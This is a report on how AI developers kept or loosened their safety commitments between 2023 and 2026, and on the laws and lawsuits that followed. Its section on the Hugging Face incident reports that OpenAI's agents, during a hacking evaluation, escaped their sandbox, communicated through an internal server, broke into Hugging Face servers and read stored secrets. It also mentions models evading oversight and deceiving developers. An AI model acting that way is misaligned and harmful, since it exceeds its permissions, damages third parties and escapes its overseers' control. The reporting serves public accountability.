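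Despite these complaints, Anthropic followed its published rule, even though this meant spending money and inconveniencing customers over a danger it had not proved. But it still launched the model, and a pause would have cost far more.

### Google's late report and OpenAI's computing pledge

In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish a report on each major new model, covering the model's limits and safety test results. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report. It published a six-page model card about three weeks later, when anyone could already use the model for free. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it published full documentation when a model became generally available.

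In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The dispute depended on the meaning of "release", which neither set of commitments had defined. Google was late if the word means the day the public can use a model, but on time if it means the day Google stops calling the model experimental. The letter asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish its safety reports on a fixed schedule.

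In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The same month, Fortune magazine, citing several people familiar with the team, reported that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

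Even with a number, the promise was open to interpretation. OpenAI did not say whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it in the last one, so in 2024 the company could still claim that it had three years left. The 20% also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been less than 1% of it by July 2026. Nobody outside the company could measure either figure, so the evidence that OpenAI neglected the promise comes from people who left or who spoke anonymously to a reporter.

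### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, with no exception for what competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards, with public notice, if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones.

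OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release changes the danger people already face. Critics thought the clause invited a race to the bottom. A careless developer might once have hoped to win customers from a more cautious OpenAI, but OpenAI had now said it might respond by becoming less cautious itself. The requirement to announce any such change still has some value, because a company that lowered its standards in private would face no questions.

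Companies also loosened promises outside their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models and sought defence partnerships.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic made the most demanding promise in the field, to pause if its protections were not ready in time. It removed the promise on 24 February 2026.

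Anthropic explained the change by describing which of its hopes for the policy had come true and which had not. The policy had led its staff to build the ASL-3 safeguards in time, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. But the test results were unclear. A model might do too well for anyone to dismiss the danger but not well enough to convince a sceptic, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had appeared before they ended. Governments, meanwhile, had become more interested in economic competition than in AI safety.

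The argument also concerned what the higher levels would have required. RAND had concluded that no company could currently protect model weights against the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to meet that standard or stop would therefore have to stop. Anthropic said it could have avoided this by making the higher levels easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

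Finally, Anthropic argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. One executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him up and orders them to ignore him if he asks for release. Anthropic's commitments were not binding in that way, because its own board could release the company from them at any time.

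In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It introduced the regular Risk Reports, the outside reviews and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals the company may miss without breaking a promise. An appendix about competitors kept a weaker form of the pause. Time reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. By September the first condition had arguably been met, since Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning. That left the second condition, which Anthropic's leaders also judge for themselves.

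Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some people had stopped giving any weight to AI companies' safety commitments, reasoning that if Anthropic could not keep such a promise, nobody else would. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives every company more reason to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained instead that Anthropic had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms, such as criminals using its Claude chatbot for fraud. She thought it was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

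Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy, and it announced this revision openly, so it did not break the policy's terms. But it was easy to foresee in 2023 that rivals would refuse to stop. By the time Anthropic withdrew its promise, which it had never had to keep, the promise had helped it gain a reputation for caution and attract recruits who valued that caution.

### The statement of November 2026

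The criticism returned on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

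*AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter, reported that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *‘Not a safe AI company’* noted that they included Nobel and Turing prize winners, a founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and campaigns for faster AI development (Constantin, 2026). The statement is another agreement among people with different reasons for supporting it. Someone who wants AI to slow down can sign because they consider Anthropic reckless, while someone who wants it to speed up can sign because Anthropic lobbies for regulation.

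The signatories are right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" describes the security change of May 2025 better than the removal of the pause, which Anthropic explained at length on its website. Google and OpenAI had also loosened promises, but the signatories single out Anthropic because, they say, it markets itself as a safety company and its rivals do not.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's broader strategy the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He acknowledged "many mistakes" but said that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also said the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in the 2023 policy, which would have required Anthropic to stop if its own protections were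 late.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An agent here is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way online and used an internal OpenAI server as a message board.

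The test contained 898 tasks, of which OpenAI's models had never solved 198. Nearly all the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents looked for the answers on other companies' computers. Many already had the answer they needed but continued because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. A few refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics.

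According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said that its customers' data was not affected. The break-in at Hugging Face took place on 11 and 12 July, after several warnings:

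| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity put the server out of action | Security staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
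| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | They began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI had protections that would probably have helped. Its products include programs that check a model's actions and written reasoning. The company had not extended all of these programs to its internal tests, because it wanted to learn what the models could do. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In a separate experiment, running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software made it over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around the test.

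OpenAI's framework did not clearly require these protections. The version in force, from April 2025, focused on release. OpenAI had to put safeguards in place before releasing a model at the "High" level, and it also needed them during development only if the model reached the "Critical" level. In hacking, a model is Critical roughly if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. The agents did exploit unknown flaws without human help, but breaking into one company falls some way short of that definition. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The framework did require OpenAI to protect a High model's weights during development, but that duty was mainly about preventing theft of the model, and in this case the intruders were the model's own agents.

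The incident therefore exposed a gap in the framework more clearly than a breach of it. Companies are supposed to use evaluation to decide which safeguards a model needs, but OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than its customers had. Other companies had the same weakness. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

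OpenAI presented the missed warnings mainly as a failure to recognise and pass on what they meant. The New York Times gave a more critical account on 29 September, in an article that also appeared in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the incident, two employees had e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models would come out on time. Reporters saw these messages, but the claim that OpenAI then added no protections comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. If they are right, OpenAI's leaders knew about the risk and put the launch date first, much like the product managers described in the interviews by Ali and colleagues.

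In October, three people recently fired by OpenAI said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI disputed this and said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Whichever account is true, employees who think a test is unsafe now have a reason to hesitate before objecting.

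After the incident, OpenAI also halted part of the training of models it planned to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and delayed its Astra model. Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule specifies who must act, what they must do and when, and it might have stopped the test on 27 June.

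### A model of the race

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all said they cared about severe risks, and all had found reasons not to bear the cost of caution alone. A simple model from game theory shows how this can happen even if nobody is lying. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause or continue. The first number in each cell is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B:

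| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing. A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

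Anthropic's argument of February 2026 concerns the top right cell, where one company stops and the other does not. The 1 stands for the stopping company's loss of customers and influence, and for its having to live with the danger from the other company's model. The table counts only what matters to the companies, so a result worth 2 to each of them could be disastrous for everybody else.

But the conclusion depends on these numbers, which are invented. Suppose a company that continues loses 1.5 points because some of its staff leave, customers distrust it or an accident damages its business. Continuing is then worth 2.5 if the other company pauses and 0.5 if it does not. Pausing is still worth 3 and 1, so it is better in both cases.

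The result changes again if a company incurs that penalty only when its rival has paused, because it then looks reckless by comparison. Continuing while the rival pauses is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from pausing together. If the rival continues, continuing is still better than pausing, by 2 to 1. Each company now does best by doing what the other does, so each will pause without being forced if it is convinced that the other will.

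Amodei thinks these pressures are strong. He says that many of the thousands of people who have applied to Anthropic or joined it did so because of some responsible practice, and that he asks those who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down why. According to him, once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's success, and his examples concern practices that rivals can copy without stopping work. Investors, at least, did not penalize Anthropic heavily in November. It raised over $81 billion in the largest share sale on record the day after several eminent scientists called it unsafe.

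OpenAI's pause is better evidence that a company can stop unilaterally. But its agents had just attacked another company, several state attorneys general were asking questions, and continuing had become damaging to OpenAI itself. An accident can create a penalty for continuing where there was none, but only after the accident has happened.

Pausing can also be worthwhile when the two companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company pauses until the other breaks the arrangement, then continues in every later round. Let *d* be the value a company puts on the next round relative to the present one. Pausing every time is worth 3 in each round, or 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Breaking the arrangement is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Pausing is at least as good when *d* is 0.5 or more.

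That arrangement works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and training runs are easy to hide. It also fails if the companies expect the race to end soon. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic warned that an AI system able to design its own successor could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A company that expects whoever builds the first such system to win the race permanently has little reason to care about later rounds.

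The model does not show that a promise to pause unilaterally is pointless. Staff can cite the promise to an impatient executive, and if the company does stop, its sacrifice gives governments evidence that the danger is real. A company that is six months ahead can also pause for several months without losing its lead. The case against such promises is strongest for companies that are level with their rivals or behind, and for pauses with no obvious end. The objection that a company facing a ruinous pause has a strong incentive to decide that its model has not reached the threshold also has some force. Anthropic's surviving promise to delay when it is in the lead fits this reasoning fairly well, but it would be more useful if somebody other than Anthropic decided when it applied.

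### Calls for common rules

By the summer of 2026, both companies said that pausing or slowing down required others to take part. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-funded laboratories in several countries agreed to stop "under the same conditions". OpenAI said that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

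The incident at Hugging Face led Amodei to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed slowing, but not stopping, the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would seek agreements with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products.

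In the model's terms, outside evaluators let each company see whether the others are keeping their word, and a law can make continuing worse for a company than pausing. In his November essay, Amodei asks for such a law, which would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies, and set speed limits to prevent fully automatic self-improvement. He still rejects a halt because he thinks it could hand the lead to authoritarian states and that developers can build AI safely.

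Karpf objected that the leading company should not set the pace for everyone. A general slowdown would suit the leader, which would keep its position at less risk. Smaller companies have a similar complaint. Mistral, the French developer that came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that letting a handful of companies decide in private what was safe for everyone else was itself a risk. These are good reasons to let a public body set the limits, but weaker reasons to have no limits, because a rule that benefits the company proposing it can still prevent harm.

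OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want the leading developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman said that in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI had again paused work on its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". They argued that common rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

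OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. All developers could calculate it, which makes it easier to compare than a judgement about weapons. But it does not directly measure whether a model can break into a computer or will obey its instructions, and the score depends on which text the developers use. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

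## 2025 to 2026: laws that hold companies to their own published frameworks

California already had a law on frontier models when Anthropic and OpenAI called for common rules in the autumn of 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that violates its own framework may also be breaking state law. It does not set capability thresholds or prescribe safeguards.

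California had already used this method for privacy. Since 2004 it has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. The state can punish a website that breaks its own policy, though it does not decide how long the website may store an address.

Legislators had also tried setting the standard for AI themselves. In 2024 Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53, got a bill through the California legislature to bar developers from releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after she and legislators agreed on amendments. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties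 "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Hochul had a point. A court can judge a company's conduct much more easily against its own framework than against a word such as "unreasonable", though the drawback is that the company decides what the framework says.

### What SB 53 requires

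SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must meet all of the law's requirements. Smaller developers must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but they do not need a framework. The legislature conceded in *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks too, and that this might require another law.

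The California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's own framework sets the threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an attack that killed 200 people would count under the law but not under OpenAI's framework. Neither definition covers unfair hiring or misuse of personal data.

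Under the section of the code that the California Legislature (2025) added, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The main ones leave the company a great deal to decide:

| Subject | What the company decides |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how to assess models against them | Where the thresholds lie and which tests to run |
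| Safeguards | How strong they must be |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Who decides, and by what standard |
| Outside evaluators | How much to use them, and with what access |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Which thieves to defend against |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that evade oversight | Which uses to monitor, and how closely |

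xAI's limit of August 2025, under which a model should answer fewer than one in 20 requests on a restricted list, shows how the duty to comply works. Suppose a large developer puts that limit in its framework and then releases a model that answers one in ten. The state can show a violation from the test results alone. If the framework only called for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the state would have to argue about what is sufficient. The company could also relax its limit to one in five. SB 53 allows this, but the company must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

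Companies may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years so an investigator can still ask for it. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

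A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and deaths or injuries that result from the theft of model weights or a loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

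OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face under these rules, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody was killed or injured, and KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to measure deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have had to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

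Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. In August 2026 OpenAI asked for SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law also bars retaliation against employees who work on serious risks and report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. These protections may matter more than the fine, because most breaches of a framework would be visible only from inside the company.

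### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The frameworks and reports on new models that it requires are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days California allows. The definition of an incident has the same exception for tests as California's.

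New York also has a new office in its Department of Financial Services dedicated to supervising large developers. They must file a statement identifying themselves and, if privately held, their owners, and must help fund the office, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. But the office can write further rules, which it could use to make vague frameworks more exact without new legislation.

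Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, which no other state had required. An auditor can establish that a committee met, saw the test results and signed its decision. The auditor's ability to judge whether the safeguards were good enough will depend on how precisely the company's framework defines "good enough".

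### The European code of practice

The European Union first set binding duties, then offered companies a way to show they meet them. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A model is presumed to be covered if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

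These duties are nearly as general as a principle. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives more detail on how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can point to the code as evidence of compliance. Those that refuse have the same duties and must demonstrate compliance by other means.

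Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories must have a framework much like those the companies already had, but the chapter fixes more of the content. Every signatory with a covered model must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful large-scale manipulation of people. OpenAI had dropped political persuasion from its framework three months earlier. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and allow a safety margin. They also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

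| | California's SB 53 | The EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | The company | The company, but they must be measurable |
| Outside evaluation | The company describes its approach | Required, with two exceptions |
| Who receives the full framework? | The public, with redactions | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets a summary if needed to limit the risk |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
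| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The code's incident rules cover more events than California's and set shorter deadlines. They call for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model to be reported within five days, even if nobody is hurt. This wording fits the events at Hugging Face much more closely than California's does, but it is unclear how it applies to a research model that a company never put on the European market.

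A signatory still decides where each tier begins and how much risk is acceptable, then justifies these choices to the AI Office in a report before it releases the model. The AI Office can reject the reasoning, as a data protection authority can reject a bad impact assessment.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, among others, had signed the whole code. Mistral had never published the framework it promised in Seoul, and the code requires it to give one to the AI Office for any covered model. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

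During the first year, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and impose fines. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement may take years, judging by Europe's law on large online platforms. The first platforms had to comply with that law in August 2023, and the Commission imposed its first fine under it, on X, in December 2025.

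### The incentive to write a vaguer framework

If a state punishes companies for departing from their own published frameworks, a company can protect itself by promising less. A company that promises its classifiers will block at least 99% of the requests on a test list breaks the law if it releases a model whose classifiers block 98%. If it had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, releasing the same model would probably be lawful.

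The strength of this incentive depends on the penalty. Suppose the company with the 99% promise has a 10% chance of missing its target in a given year, and the state has a 50% chance of finding out. Under SB 53, the expected fine is at most 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $50,000, which gives the company little reason either to be vague or to comply. In Europe, where the fine can reach 3% of turnover, a company with €20 billion in sales could owe up to €600 million, and the expected fine at the same odds would be up to €30 million. European companies therefore have a much stronger reason to be vague, so Europe needs its rule that tiers be measurable more than California would.

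Fines are only part of the cost, because a proven breach would also attract bad publicity and lawsuits, including from shareholders.

No before-and-after comparison has isolated the effect of SB 53 on the frameworks, and the timing of the known changes does not show whether the law influenced them. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard that May, months before Newsom signed the law. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the reasons it gave would have applied without any law.

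Putting legal requirements and voluntary aims in separate documents is a clearer response to the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI also has a separate governance framework for legal requirements. This arrangement lets a company put the minimum in the text it must obey and its higher aims elsewhere. The company would not escape the law completely, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers anything a developer publishes.

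Privacy policies are a better test because they have existed for longer. In 2020 Thomas Linden and colleagues compared thousands of websites' policies from before and after the GDPR, which specifies what companies must tell people about their data. The policies became longer, covered more of the required subjects and, on average, became more specific, but many covered more subjects in less specific language. This suggests that a list of required contents can outweigh the incentive to be vague, though not for every company. The GDPR also carries fines of up to 4% of turnover for the worst breaches, and its authorities can reject explanations that are too general. SB 53 also lists required subjects, but no official approves the text.

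Other pressures discourage vague frameworks. METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute compare frameworks publicly, and a company that deletes a threshold risks a lower grade and awkward questions from customers. Illinois's auditors will need something definite to check. SB 53 leaves open how courts should read an unclear framework. They could read it against the company that wrote it, as they often do in contract disputes, which would make ambiguity a risk to the company. Or they could read it in the company's favor, as they often do before imposing a penalty.

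### A disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 concerned such an ambiguity. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" risk for hacking. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards on models with that rating, to stop a model from deceiving the company, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken California's law (Fortune, 2026).

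OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report it published with the model.

Outsiders cannot easily tell who read the sentence correctly, but the timing supports the critics. A company that notices an unclear safety rule can amend it before releasing a model. OpenAI instead explained its rule in the release documents, when it had the most to gain from the lenient reading. If a court accepted such a late explanation as a defence, a developer could wait until a rule became burdensome before deciding what it meant.

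### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face incident

Private organisations cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, so those that wanted to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in had to use other laws. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a complaint dated 29 September 2026 in San Francisco. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, taking or using data and introducing harmful code. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

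LASST also relies on a Californian rule, in force since January 2026, that a defendant who developed or used an AI cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", so OpenAI cannot avoid liability by blaming its agents. But LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which is difficult because OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The court may also first have to decide whether LASST can sue over a break-in at Hugging Face, which LASST does not run.

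On 12 November four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They asked the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad statute against unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices.

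The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens largely with the companies' own warnings. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly, and a statement in Anthropic's share-sale documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If such evidence succeeds in court, executives will have a reason to say less about danger, much as penalties for breaking a framework give companies a reason to promise less. Share-sale rules limit how much they can leave out, because a company that hides a serious risk from investors can also be sued.

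### California's case against OpenAI

Official pressure began in August, when 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)) and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued another in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

Bonta could have sought up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but the heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers dangers to the wider community. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while removing safeguards from them and ignoring signs that they had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies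 and admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The deception claim resembles the FTC's case against Everalbum, which used a company's voluntary statements as evidence against it. The claim does not depend on whether the incident was reportable or on how OpenAI's framework defined a dangerous model. The state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but courts can count violations of the older law by the number of people misled, and ChatGPT has many users.

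OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" faced, and Anthropic and Meta had admitted similar break-ins. This may be a good reason to investigate them too, but it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI described its testing inaccurately. The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

Bonta can also hold OpenAI to a binding agreement with security commitments, which the company signed in 2025 when it needed his approval to restructure as a more conventional company. One commitment was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a POLITICO report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI cannot change this agreement alone, although it can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes.

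## September to December 2026: the White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and President Trump signed a new set of safety promises at the White House. On 4 December, a British charity published ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, after confidential talks that included people from four of those companies: Google (through Google DeepMind), Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House promises soon had deadlines, while the charity's principles read much like those of the 2010s.

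### A one-page accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea and circulated the draft. The idea came out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat beside him at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who helped gather support among the executives due to have lunch with Trump. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

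The accord called for developers to adopt four layers of safety controls, but set no timetable or penalty. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run many other developers' models, did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch and both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023.

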